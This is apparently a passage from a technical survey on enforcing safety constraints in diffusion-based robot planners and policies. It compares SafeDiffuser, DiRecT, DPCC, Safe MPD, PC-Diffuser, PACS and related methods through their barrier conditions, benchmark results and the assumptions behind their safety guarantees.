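where $\alpha$ is now a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a robot 1 metre from an obstacle may come no closer than 70 centimetres at the next planned moment and 49 at the one after. At $\alpha = 1$ the condition only requires the next state to be safe. SafeDiffuser instead applies the barrier condition from one denoising step to the next, so it limits how the draft changes, not how the robot moves.

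### SafeDiffuser

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a system that a controller can steer. Each planned state $s_t^i$ moves as denoising proceeds. The change made by the network gives its velocity, which a correction can alter. Because the starting noise usually breaks the constraints, the method requires every planned state to be safe by the last denoising step rather than throughout, a property that Xiao and colleagues call finite-time diffusion invariance.

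For each planned moment $t$, the corrected velocity $\nu_t^i$ has to satisfy

$$\nabla b(s_t^i)\cdot\nu_t^i + \varepsilon\,\big(b(s_t^i) - \gamma\big) \ \ge\ 0$$

where $\varepsilon > 0$ sets the rate and $\gamma$ is a small safety margin. A quadratic program finds the velocities closest to those of ordinary denoising that satisfy this inequality.

In the earlier round table example, $b(s) = \lVert s - c\rVert^2 - 1$. Suppose a waypoint is 1.2 metres from the table's centre, and ordinary denoising would move it 0.5 metres straight towards the centre, into the table. At the waypoint, $b = 0.44$ and the gradient has length 2.4. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a step length of 1, the waypoint may move inwards by at most $0.43/2.4 = 0.18$ metres. It stops 1.02 metres from the centre, just outside the edge.

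If a waypoint starts inside the table, the same inequality pushes it out. The shortfall $\gamma - b$ shrinks at least exponentially, so after $N$ denoising steps

$$b(s_t^0) \ \ge\ \gamma - \big(\gamma - b(s_t^N)\big)\,e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

The theorem requires $\gamma$ to be at least as large as the second term, so the guaranteed margin is non-negative. Xiao and colleagues use $N = 256$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ in their maze, which makes the exponential about $10^{-111}$ and the margin almost exactly 0.01.

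The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The function $b$ is known and continuously differentiable.
- The correction satisfies the inequality for every planned state at every denoising step. The theorem assumes that this is possible. It is not possible exactly at the table's centre, where the gradient is zero, and overlapping constraints can contradict one another.
- Denoising behaves like a continuous motion whose velocity doesn't change too abruptly. A real program takes finite steps, and Xiao and colleagues assume that these are small enough.

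The theorem does not include the robot's dynamics, so it covers the planned states but not the motion between them or whether the robot can follow the plan. Xiao and colleagues suggest a separate barrier-based controller to keep the robot safe between planned states.

### Waypoints that stick to the edge

The table example also shows why a safe plan can be useless. If the draft runs through an obstacle, the correction may push neighbouring waypoints out on opposite sides. The barrier condition then stops them from crossing the obstacle to rejoin each other. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, which they define as a waypoint that lies exactly on the obstacle's edge and is more than a set distance from the previous waypoint.

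SafeDiffuser has three variants. The robust variant, described so far, enforces the condition throughout denoising. The relaxed variant lets waypoints break the condition during the early steps, with a penalty in the quadratic program, and enforces it strictly in the last ten steps, so waypoints can pass through the obstacle while the route is still taking shape. The time-varying variant achieves something similar by starting with a tiny obstacle and growing it to full size during denoising.

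Xiao and colleagues tested the variants in a maze with two added obstacles, an ellipse and a more rectangular shape, which the training paths did not avoid. In the table, the worst margin is the lowest value of $b$ for the ellipse across 100 runs. The trap rate is the share of plans with at least one trapped waypoint.

| Method | Worst margin | Score | Seconds per denoising step | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
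| Diffuser | −0.983 | 1.598 | 0.006 | not given |
| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | 0.384 | 0.053 | not given |
| Robust | +0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 | 100% |
| Robust, closed form | +0.010 | 1.536 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Relaxed | +0.010 | 1.557 | 0.107 | 46% |
| Relaxed, closed form | +0.010 | 1.544 | 0.007 | 36% |
| Time-varying | +0.003 | 1.543 | 0.107 | 47% |
| Time-varying, closed form | +0.003 | 1.588 | 0.007 | 48% |

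The margin is −1 at the centre of the ellipse and 0 on its edge. Diffuser's worst plan passed through a point 13% of the way from the centre to the edge. With classifier guidance, which here pushes waypoints out whenever they enter an obstacle, the worst plan was still less than halfway out, and the score fell by three quarters. Xiao and colleagues explain that the waypoints keep re-entering the obstacles, so the repeated pushes disrupt denoising. The robust and relaxed variants ended with a margin of 0.01, as they were set to, and their scores fell by no more than 5%.

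The trap rates are a more serious problem. Every plan from the robust variant had at least two trapped waypoints. The other variants did better, but more than a third of their plans still had a trap. Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust variant when all obstacles, and the combined shapes of any that overlap, are convex, arguing that no traps can then occur. But the round table is convex and can still separate two neighbouring waypoints, which suggests that traps can occur in this case too.

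The time-varying variant also does not quite satisfy its theorem, which requires the obstacle to reach full size at the last step. The published growth curve ends at 99.3% of the required value of $b + 1$, so a waypoint could end up just inside the obstacle's edge, although none did in the 100 runs.

A plan with 256 denoising steps takes about 27 seconds with the general quadratic program and 1.8 seconds with the closed form, compared with 1.5 seconds for Diffuser. The closed form handles only the two constraints with the smallest margins at each step, so in a crowded room it ignores the others until their margins are among the two smallest. Correcting only the last ten steps also saves time, and took 0.011 seconds per step on average. Correcting only the final step could leave violations, and Xiao and colleagues found that at least three corrected steps were necessary.

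SafeDiffuser also enforced a height limit on simulated walking and hopping robots and joint limits on a robot arm. In some tests, a robot moving upwards faster had to stay farther below the roof. Clipping the height at the limit is simpler and works for a fixed roof, but it doesn't work when the limit depends on speed. The robust variant met both kinds of limit, though the walking robot's score was slightly lower (0.312 compared with 0.346).

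### Constraining only the finished plan

A constraint on positions applies to the finished plan and is a poor test of a noisy draft. Early in denoising, noise alone may put a waypoint inside an obstacle that it will end up well clear of. Projecting the waypoint out at that stage is unnecessary, and doing so repeatedly can push drafts away from the ones the network was trained on.

DiRecT, the method proposed by Giaretta and colleagues, corrects an estimate of the finished plan instead. Each denoising step has four parts.

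1. Make an ordinary denoising step to get the draft $\tau^{i-1}$.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean plan $\hat\tau$ behind this draft.
3. Find the plan $\hat\tau^\star$ that meets the constraints and stays close to $\hat\tau$. The solver can also take a cost into account, such as path length.
4. Shift the draft by a scaled version of the correction:

$$\tau^{i-1} \leftarrow \tau^{i-1} + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\,\big(\hat\tau^\star - \hat\tau\big)$$

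The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}$ is close to 0 in the early steps and close to 1 at the end. Corrections therefore change the early drafts little, and the later steps determine the details. After the last step, DiRecT returns $\hat\tau^\star$ itself.

Giaretta and colleagues prove that the returned plan meets the constraints if the last optimization problem has a solution, because the algorithm returns that solution. In practice the solver also has to find it, which can be hard when the permitted set has a complicated shape. Planning without constraints and projecting once at the end would give the same guarantee, so the earlier corrections are useful only if they improve the plan or make the last problem easier to solve. They seem to help, since DiRecT met the safety constraints more often than a single projection at the end in tests with up to 20 robots sharing a space.

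The main comparison used two versions of a maze and a robot arm, all with obstacles added after training. A run counted as safe if the executed motion avoided every obstacle.

| Method | Safe runs, broad maze | Score | Safe runs, narrow maze | Score | Safe runs, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 1.60 | 0% | 1.60 | 6% |
| Penalty guidance | 4% | 1.59 | 0% | 1.62 | 88% |
| Projection at each step | 22% | 1.12 | 78% | 0.16 | 77% |
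| Augmented Lagrangian | 8% | −0.01 | 0% | 0.16 | 22% |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 4% | 1.19 | 0% | 0.74 | 37% |
| DiRecT | 97% | 1.50 | 94% | 1.62 | 100% |

In the narrow maze, projection kept 78% of runs safe, but its score was only a tenth of Diffuser's. DiRecT was the only method with both high safety and a high score in the mazes.

These results may exaggerate the difference because the older methods were not run in their original form. Giaretta and colleagues added an approximate model of the dynamics to every method as a constraint and solved the resulting problems with a general-purpose optimizer. Under these conditions, SafeDiffuser took 149 seconds per plan in the broad maze, far longer than in Xiao and colleagues' own tests. DiRecT was also slow in the mazes, taking 18 seconds per plan in the broad one and 98 in the narrow one, but it took only 0.7 seconds on the robot arm.

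DiRecT can also constrain a diffusion policy. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block, Giaretta and colleagues imposed a speed limit and asked for pairs of trajectories that differed from each other. The ordinary diffusion policy kept to the limit in 65% of samples, while DiRecT kept to it in all of them. Task completion hardly changed, at 0.92 compared with 0.93, but generating a sample took 0.37 seconds instead of 0.14.

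### When the whole route is blocked

Small corrections work when a plan clips the corner of a bed. If the bed blocks the whole left side of the corridor, a plan that goes left needs a different route, and pushing its waypoints out of the bed may leave the robot stuck in front of the bed.

Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, measured this problem in three simulated settings, each with three different sets of new obstacles. They compared SafeDiffuser with two barrier methods for flow-matching planners, SafeFlow and SafeFlowMatcher. SafeFlowMatcher first generates a complete path without constraints and then corrects it. The correction inequality differs from SafeDiffuser's in one useful way. When the rate of correction is proportional to the shortfall, the shortfall never quite reaches zero, which is why SafeDiffuser needs a positive $\gamma$. SafeFlowMatcher makes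 the rate proportional to a power $\rho$ of the shortfall, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The shortfall $V$ then disappears after a time of at most

$$\frac{V^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon(1-\rho)}$$

once the strict phase of the correction begins. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, a shortfall of 1 disappears within 2 units of correction time.

All three methods produced safe paths in at least 98% of episodes, but the paths often stopped short of the goal. Depending on the setting and the obstacles, SafeFlowMatcher's paths reached the goal in 0% to 53% of episodes, and SafeDiffuser's in 0% to 34%. The uncorrected planner reached the goal in 50% to 100% of episodes, but its paths were safe in at most 38%.

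When a new obstacle appears, Latent Barrier Steering first changes the route and then corrects the waypoints. It requires a planner trained with a latent, a short list of numbers that selects the kind of path. Training arranges the latents so that similar values produce similar paths.

1. It adjusts the latent to increase the smallest safety margin along the path. A barrier inequality sets how fast the margin has to improve, and the method makes the smallest adjustment that achieves this.
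2. It corrects any remaining violations waypoint by waypoint, as SafeFlowMatcher does.

In all nine tests, the paths were safe in every episode and reached the goal in 82% to 100% of episodes. Both stages were necessary. With the hardest obstacles, paths from the first stage alone reached the goal in at least 95% of episodes but were safe in only 10% to 20%.

Random sampling was a poor substitute for the first stage. Zhang, Li and da Silva drew 64 latents, kept the one whose path had the largest safety margin and then corrected that path. This method reached the goal in 0%, 36% and 0% of episodes in the three settings. The path with the largest margin may stay far from the obstacles by never approaching the goal. The test is therefore weak evidence about a planner that discards unsafe paths and then chooses the one that ends nearest the goal.

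The theorem for the first stage guarantees that the latent reaches a safe value in finite time if it stays within a region where small changes have small effects, and if some small change always improves an unsafe path. In practice, the first stage usually fell short of its target margin, and with the hardest obstacles it left 84% to 90% of paths for the second stage to finish. It took 0.35 to 4.5 seconds, and it can't be added to an ordinary planner such as Diffuser, which has no such latent.

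### What the operator has to supply

Apart from the labels in Decision Diffuser, all these methods need someone to have written the constraint in a form a program can evaluate. Rejection needs only a yes-or-no check. Penalties, primal-dual methods and barriers also need a gradient, as do most solvers that carry out projection for complicated constraints. "Stay 30 centimetres from the bed" meets these requirements once the bed's position is known, but "Don't startle the patient" does not.

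Xiao and colleagues list the need for a constraint formula as a limitation and suggest learning constraints from recorded behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest outlining obstacles in camera images, or training a network to predict violations from past ones. Offline RL methods with a cost budget don't need a formula because they learn from a cost recorded at each step. If the constraint is learned, however, the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy, and corrections can exploit the network's errors just as guidance exploits those of a return predictor.

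An exact formula can still contain wrong measurements. Constrained Diffusers assumes the constraints contain no uncertainty, and SafeDiffuser's theorem also takes the function $b$ as given. If the robot's sensors place the bed 10 centimetres too far to the left, a plan that passes 1 centimetre to the right of the measured bed will hit the real one.

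## Does a plan that meets the constraints produce safe motion?

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, and its next three planned positions are 1 metre, 50 centimetres and 1 centimetre from the wall, half a second apart. All three positions are safe, but the robot reaches the last one at about 1 metre per second. If it can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 25 centimetres to stop.

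SafeDiffuser would accept this plan if its barrier function measured only the distance to the wall, because its condition applies between denoising steps. That condition compares the third position in one draft with the third position in the next, never with the second position. The discrete barrier condition between planned moments would reject the plan. At $\alpha = 0.3$, it would allow a robot 50 centimetres from the wall to come no closer than 35 centimetres at the next moment.

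A correction can also produce waypoints that no robot could follow. Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, tested this on simulated walking and hopping robots under a low roof. They picked a series of safe body states and connected them either with a diffusion model or with simple curves such as straight lines and splines. For the walking robot, the curves kept a larger margin from the roof, at least 0.45 compared with 0.30 for the diffusion model. But the robot scored 0.496 with the diffusion model and at most 0.024 with the curves, because walking depends on balance and on the feet pushing against the ground, which the curves don't account for.

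### How safety corrections can spoil a plan

Yang and colleagues attribute many infeasible plans to what they call manifold rupture. The learned score pulls a draft towards the data manifold, and a safety correction can push it away. Their theorem considers one small denoising step of size $\eta$:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \tau^i + \eta\, s_\theta(\tau^i, i) + \sqrt{\eta}\, z + \eta F$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the learned score, $z$ is fresh noise and $F$ is the safety correction. Let $d(\tau)$ be the distance from the manifold, $F_\perp$ the part of $F$ that points straight away from it, and $C$ an upper bound on the length of the score. If

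$$d(\tau^i)\,\big(F_\perp - C\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}R > 0$$

then, for a small enough step, the expected squared distance from the manifold grows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(\tau^{i-1})^2 \,\big|\, \tau^i\big] > d(\tau^i)^2$$

The constant $R$ bounds the effect of the fresh noise, which depends on how the manifold curves and how many directions lead off it.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a draft has 1,536 numbers and the manifold is flat with 20 dimensions. Then $R$ is 1,516, so at a distance of 1 the condition requires the outward push to exceed $C$ by more than 758. But on a flat manifold, fresh noise increases the expected squared distance, so a much weaker push, or none at all, can cause drift. The theorem covers only a single step, and later steps may bring the draft back. It therefore explains how a plan could become infeasible but doesn't prove that the finished plan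 will be.

To check whether such strong corrections occur in practice, Yang and colleagues compared the size of SafeDiffuser-style corrections with the size of the score in a maze. In each of 100 episodes, the correction was larger than the score at least once. When the correction was active, its median size was 78.7 times that of the score. These measurements do not establish that the theorem's condition held, because they cover the whole correction, including any part that runs along the manifold, and Yang and colleagues did not measure $R$.

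### SafeDiffuser in a second maze test

Yang and colleagues then ran several planners on 100 random start-goal pairs in a large simulated maze. They added one circular unsafe region near a narrow corner. In the table, the planned margin is the smallest signed distance between the plan and the edge of that region, so a negative value means a planned position lies inside it. The other columns describe the executed runs.

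| Method | Planned margin | Reached the goal safely | Hit a wall | Hit the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.924 | 52% | 26% | 21% |
| Classifier guidance | −0.922 | 52% | 26% | 21% |
| Moving waypoints to the edge | about 0 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | +0.010 | 36% | 40% | 23% |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | +0.770 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

SafeDiffuser kept every planned position outside the region by exactly the set margin. But the robot still entered the region about as often as it did with plain Diffuser, and it hit walls more often. In one example, the plan crossed the region between two safe waypoints, as in the earlier round-table case.

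Several details of the test favour the new method. Yang and colleagues ran the older planners themselves, following the published code, and used SafeDiffuser's robust variant, the one most prone to trapped waypoints. The relaxed variant might have done better, although Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust one for convex obstacles such as this circle. Classifier guidance had almost no effect here but changed both margins and scores in Xiao and colleagues' test, so the guidance may have been too weak here. The maze also had only one unsafe region. The new method's 98% was its best result across nine values of a training parameter, but the others gave 85% to 97%, still far above 52%.

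Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser applies constraints by choosing a route through a graph before denoising, rather than by correcting the motion during denoising. A network sorts the recorded states into clusters, which become the nodes of the graph. The method connects two nodes if some recording moved from one to the other within a fixed time. When a new constraint appears, it deletes the nodes whose typical state breaks the constraint and finds the remaining route to the goal with the lowest total weight. The weight includes both distance and how rarely each transition appears in the recordings. A diffusion model then fills in the motion between successive nodes. When Yang and colleagues used distance alone, success fell to 80%.

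Deleting unsafe nodes doesn't ensure that the motion between the remaining nodes is safe. Yang and colleagues bound the probability that a segment strays too far from the route:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le 2M\exp\!\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2 H}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of segments, $\delta$ the smallest safety margin along the route, $\sigma$ the size of random deviations and $H$ the length of the plan. The bound assumes that segments deviate independently, like random walks fixed at both ends. It also needs many segments to be useful. If $2\delta^2/(\sigma^2 H) = 0.2$, the bound is 2.7 for 10 segments, which is no limit on a probability, and 0.5% for 50.

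### Projecting onto motions the robot can make

*Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) adds the robot's dynamics to the projection, so that each planned state must follow from the previous state and action. Its method, DPCC, projects the plan after every denoising step. Once denoising is finished, DPCC executes the first action and plans again.

The model of the dynamics is never exact, so the true next state is

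$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t, \qquad \lVert w_t \rVert \le \gamma$$

where $w_t$ is the model's error. DPCC therefore plans with tightened constraints, which shrink the permitted region by $\gamma$ on every side. If the predicted next state lies in the smaller region, the true one lies in the original region, and the same argument applies at the next moment.

Römer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pass six obstacles while avoiding new forbidden areas. They set $\gamma$ to 2.5 centimetres. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

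| Method | Original constraints | Tightened constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 9% | 13% |
| Repeated projection without dynamics | 7% | 7% |
| One projection with dynamics, at the end | 32% | 96% |
| DPCC | 49% | 98% |

Diffuser also scored 7% without any constraints in its planner, so projection that ignored the dynamics had no benefit. Tightening the constraints and using the dynamics model account for most of the improvement. Repeating the projection added only two percentage points once the constraints were tightened, though DPCC also reached the goal in about 13% fewer time steps.

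*Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) confirms how much success depends on the margin. In its hardest layout, two versions of DPCC succeeded in 46% and 56% of runs without constraint tightening, and in 100% and 94% with a margin of 2.5 centimetres. The paper's own method succeeded in 74% of runs without tightening and 90% with it.

DPCC usually succeeded even when its model of the arm's motion was quite inaccurate. Römer and colleagues gave the projection the wrong duration for each time step, so it overestimated or underestimated how far the arm would move per action. The arm succeeded in 99% of runs with half the true duration and 95% with twice the true duration. The success rate fell to 86% with a quarter of the true duration and 77% with four times the true duration.

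The guarantee has two weak points. Römer and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from 100 runs, so a later error could exceed it. The theorem also assumes that the projection finds a permitted plan at every moment. A fast robot may be in a safe position but have no safe plan left, because it can no longer stop before hitting a wall. The arm in this test accepted velocities as commands, so it could stop almost immediately.

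The solver may also miss a plan that exists. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving the solver a better starting point. They first use the gradient of a barrier condition to guide each draft away from obstacles, and the gradient of a similar condition for progress to guide it towards the goal. In the second half of denoising, they project the draft onto the set of safe and feasible plans.

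With stationary obstacles, D-SafeMPC reached the goal safely in 80% of runs, compared with 90% for the best version of DPCC. With moving obstacles, D-SafeMPC outperformed the best DPCC version in each of three settings, with 100%, 88% and 93% compared with 80%, 60% and 75%. Sayar and colleagues ran each planner only 20 times per setting, so the difference with stationary obstacles is two runs. They also gave their planner the exact future positions of the moving obstacles. They tested the method on a real arm, but with its dynamic limits scaled down to 5%, which keeps tracking errors small.

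### When the dynamics are only available as a simulator

Projection with dynamics is harder for a legged robot, because engineers often have a simulator for it but no equation that an optimizer could use. *DDAT* describes a projection that only needs to run the simulator. From the current state $s_t$, it simulates every combination of extreme motor commands $v_1, \dots, v_q$. The resulting states are the corners of a region that approximates everywhere the robot could be one moment later:

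$$\mathcal{C}(s_t) = \mathrm{conv}\{f(s_t, v_1), \dots, f(s_t, v_q)\}$$

The symbol conv stands for the smallest convex region containing all these corners. The method replaces the next planned state with the nearest point in this region, then repeats from there. A robot dog with 12 motors has 4,096 combinations of extreme commands, so for some models the method instead takes the command that the diffusion model predicts, corrects it slightly, and simulates the result. The resulting motion is feasible by construction, at least in the simulator.

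For a simulated walking robot, projection reduced the average distance between a planned state and the nearest reachable one from 0.31 to 0.0005. For a simulated quadcopter flying a slalom between obstacles, no plans succeeded when projection began with the first, noisiest drafts. About 80% succeeded when projection began later, once the drafts were no longer mostly noise, or was applied only at the end.

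A real robot dog also walked for 10 seconds without any correction to its course. It had to cover 3 metres inside a corridor 1 metre wide. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with projection and in 10 of 30 without it. The trials used only three plans per method, each repeated ten times, so a single good or bad plan affected ten of a method's 30 trials.

Even when the plan was feasible, the robot left the corridor in 5 of the 30 trials, because small errors add up when a robot doesn't check its position as it moves. The method also assumes a perfect simulator and a convex set of reachable states. The second assumption fails when a foot hits the ground, since a slightly different command can then lead to a very different motion.

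### Simulating every candidate

A plan may be safe until it ends but leave a robot moving too fast to avoid a crash just afterwards. Kim, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding*, rule this out by requiring an escape manoeuvre at every step. Their planner, Safe MPD, has no trained network. It estimates each denoising step by simulating 20,000 variations of the current plan and averaging them, giving more weight to those that score better on the planning objective.

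Before averaging, the planner checks each candidate moment by moment:

1. Simulate the next command with the vehicle's known dynamics.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a backup policy, which in these tests brings the vehicle to a stop.
3. If the vehicle stays safe until it has stopped, accept the command and move on.
4. Otherwise, discard the rest of the candidate and replace it with the backup manoeuvre.

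An average of safe candidates can be unsafe, so the planner runs the same check on the finished plan. If the vehicle starts where the backup policy can keep it safe, it can stay safe forever, even after the plan ends.

Kim and colleagues tested the planner on parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials for each vehicle. A tractor with a trailer is hard to park because it can jackknife in reverse. For two tractor-trailer models, the shielded planner had no violations and parked successfully in 100% and 98% of trials. Violations occurred in 36% and 19% of trials with a penalty for unsafe states, and in 43% and 20% with guidance. The shielded planner needed 0.6 seconds for the simpler model and 1.6 seconds for the one with realistic acceleration, which takes longer to stop and so requires longer simulations. Projection was impractical because it took 33 minutes for an ordinary car with only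 six obstacles.

The proof assumes that the model is exact and that the vehicle is safe between checks. With checks 0.25 seconds apart, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 50 centimetres between checks. The planner, like others without a trained network, also cannot copy how human drivers park.

### Keeping the path and changing the speed

*PC-Diffuser* combines a trained driving planner with a vehicle model. Its filter changes only how fast the car follows the learned route, on the grounds that steering away from that route can lead the car somewhere worse. In one test scene, another method avoided oncoming traffic by swerving into the wrong lane.

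The filter runs inside each denoising step.

1. Estimate the finished plan from the current draft, for the car itself and for the vehicles around it.
2. Mark every vehicle whose predicted path comes close to the car's.
3. Let a tracking controller follow the planned waypoints in a simple vehicle model, which gives a steering angle and a speed for each moment.
4. Keep the steering angle. Choose the speed closest to the original one that satisfies a barrier condition for each marked vehicle.
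5. Move the simulated car forward with these commands and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next moment.
6. Use the simulated motion as the new estimate of the finished plan, add noise and go on to the next denoising step.

Steps 3 to 5 apply the barrier condition in execution time, to a motion that the vehicle model can produce. The barrier function $h$ is the gap between the centre lines of the two vehicles, minus a safe distance. With the steering fixed, $h$ changes at a rate proportional to the car's speed $v$, so the condition is

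$$k\,v \ \ge\ -\alpha(h)$$

where $k$ depends on the positions, the heading and the steering angle. If the car is approaching the other vehicle, $k$ is negative and the condition becomes a speed limit. Stopping always satisfies it, and the paper's safety theorem rests on this fact.

However, the certificate is weaker than the theorem implies. The formula leaves out the other vehicle's motion. If a car stands still while another approaches head-on at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a rate of zero, but the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The speed calculation also sets no limit on braking, and in the experiments the program could violate the condition, with a penalty, when it found no solution.

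The main test used nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recorded traffic. The researchers took a standard test set and selected all 68 scenes in which the base planner crashed, so its collision rate was 100% by construction. With the filter, the rate fell to 10.29% (7 of 68). The rate was 74% with guidance, 79% to 89% with the three SafeDiffuser variants, and 79% with a filter that could also steer. The published rates for these other methods fit a total of 70 scenes better than 68, but a difference of two scenes could not explain so large a gap.

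A test on scenes where the base planner always crashes can't show whether the filter causes new crashes in other scenes. On the full test set, the overall driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The 68 selected scenes account for about 0.04 of that rise, since they make up 7% of the set and their average score went from 0 to 0.59. The filter therefore seems to have done little harm in the other scenes, although an average can hide a few new crashes.

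*PC-Diffuser* attributes the remaining collisions to the simulator, in which other cars sometimes close in on the vehicle from all sides and make a crash unavoidable. This is plausible, but a filter that is not allowed to steer also has fewer ways to avoid a crash. Replacing the vehicle model with a simpler rule for moving along the path raised the collision rate to 21%, still far below the other methods' rates, so keeping to the route seems to matter more than the vehicle model. Correcting only the final plan gave a collision rate of 17%. The full method takes five times as long as the base planner and produces two plans a second, so a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres between plans.

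### Moving only while a safe stop is available

A diffusion policy outputs no planned states to check. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) therefore convert its action chunk into a smooth path within the arm's speed and acceleration limits. Their filter, PACS, then checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the arm could continue briefly along that path and still brake to a stop on it.

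The check uses each person's reachable set, which is everywhere their body could be before the robot arm stops, given a maximum speed and acceleration and the possible measurement error. If a hand can move at 2 metres per second and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand could be up to 40 centimetres from its last measured position. If the robot could touch the person before it has stopped, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. The robot is therefore always either following a motion with a verified stop or already stopping.

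Some tasks, such as taking an object from a person's hand, require contact. For these, PACS allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The threshold was 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand that the gripper could trap, and 0.001 for an eye.

In three tasks with a real robot arm, the unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average, and every run contained a violation. With the filter, no run contained a violation, and the success rate was 80%, compared with 79% without it. In the task of feeding a person, most runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and an additional demonstration used a real person.

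Römer and colleagues also tested a barrier filter that pushes the arm aside when a person comes near. The policy succeeded in 43% of sorting runs with this filter, compared with 80% with PACS. The push moved the arm to positions that appear in no demonstration, and the policy often failed to recover. PACS avoids this by braking, which keeps the arm on its path. The policy's inputs were camera images and joint angles without speeds, so the inputs from a stopped arm still resembled those in the demonstrations.

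The filter still reduced task success. In simulation, converting the policy's commands into joint movements lowered average success from 91% to 70%, before the filter had stopped the arm at all. PACS also cannot steer the arm around a stationary obstacle, so if somebody leaves a box in the arm's path, the arm stops in front of it and waits.

*RAIL* (2024) describes an earlier filter of this kind, which also keeps a verified backup plan. Tests in simulation and on a real robot had no collisions. The filter requires predicting what the robot will observe after each action, which is difficult for policies that use camera images, and it can make tasks take longer. The paper reports that the filter improved performance in some cases, but Römer and colleagues cite it as an example of a filter that notably reduces performance.

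*PC-Diffuser* objects to both methods because the backup manoeuvre, often an emergency stop, can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. Suppose two cars drive at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart. If both brake equally hard but the second driver reacts a second later, the second car needs 20 metres more than the first to stop and hits it. Stopping can also be dangerous for other machines. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls, and a gripper that stops while holding someone's finger keeps holding it. The objection is weaker for a robot arm on a table, where PACS was tested. It also applies in part to PC-Diffuser itself, which avoids collisions by slowing down and whose barrier condition doesn't account for how fast a car behind is approaching.

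### What every certificate assumes

Each of these methods proves or checks safety for a model of the robot and its surroundings.

| Method | Assumption about the robot | Assumption about obstacles and people |
|---|---|---|
| DPCC | Model error of at most $\gamma$ per step | Forbidden areas are known |
| DDAT | The simulator is perfect | None, because it checks only feasibility |
| Safe MPD | The model is exact | Obstacles are known and stationary |
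| D-SafeMPC | The model is exact | Future positions are known |
| PC-Diffuser | A simple vehicle model holds | The network's predictions are right |
| PACS | Tracking error has a known limit | Speed, acceleration, sensor error and delay have known limits |

A limit on model error is easier to justify than an exact model, but it must hold under the conditions in which the robot operates. A limit measured with an empty gripper may be too small once the arm lifts something heavy, and a vehicle model without tyre slip predicts too short a braking distance on ice. For some robots, a controller with a proven bound on tracking error can replace a measured limit.

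Sensor limits cover a hand that is a few centimetres from its measured position, but not one that the camera failed to detect, because the filter computes no reachable set for an undetected hand. The other planners in the table assume the obstacle positions they are given are correct, so they don't allow for even a few centimetres of error unless an engineer adds a margin.

Assuming less about how other people will move makes a plan safer but leaves the robot less room to move. PACS assumes only a maximum speed and acceleration for a person, so it does not need to predict what they will do. A person who can move at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 1 metre after half a second and within 8 metres after 4 seconds. This works for an arm that can stop in a fraction of a second, but if a car planning several seconds ahead used the same assumption, most of the road would count as blocked.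 The car therefore has to rely on predictions, and its certificate fails when another driver does something the network did not predict.

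## What happens when the scene is unfamiliar or has been tampered with?

When a camera-based policy encounters a new object, different lighting, or an arm position absent from its demonstrations, it still outputs a smooth action chunk, because denoising produces something like a recorded motion whatever the camera shows. On real robots, some scene changes had little effect, but a change in table height cut one diffusion policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%. Deliberate tampering with the camera images hurt performance even more.

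### How small errors compound

A policy's own errors can carry it into unfamiliar states. Suppose a robot should follow the centre line of a corridor, and each action chunk adds an error of 1 centimetre. If $e_k$ is the offset after $k$ chunks, then

$$e_{k+1} = \lambda\, e_k + 1\ \text{cm}$$

where $\lambda$ describes how the policy responds to being off course. A policy that corrects half of any offset has $\lambda = 0.5$, and its offset never exceeds 2 centimetres. With $\lambda = 1$ the offset reaches 20 centimetres after 20 chunks. If the unfamiliar view makes the policy steer slightly the wrong way, so that $\lambda = 1.1$, it reaches 57 centimetres.

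All three policies make the same error on the centre line, so a test on recorded states can't distinguish them. Skilled demonstrators seldom stray, so the recordings may contain few examples of how to return. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found that flow-matching policies were better than regression policies at hanging up a tool, which takes precision, although both kinds predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations equally well.

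An error can also sustain itself. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies to put a ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. The demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy learned the pause, and its arm rarely started moving. After the policy output a chunk of actions that kept the arm still, the cameras showed an unchanged scene, so it output another chunk that did the same. Cutting the pause from the recordings removed the failure.

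Chunk length may have contributed. The policy predicted 1.6 seconds at a time, less than the typical pause, so a chunk from the start of a typical recording contained no movement. ACT, a transformer policy without denoising, predicted 3.3 seconds at a time and did start moving. But π0.5 also started moving, and it predicted only 1.7 seconds, so chunk length can't be the whole explanation.

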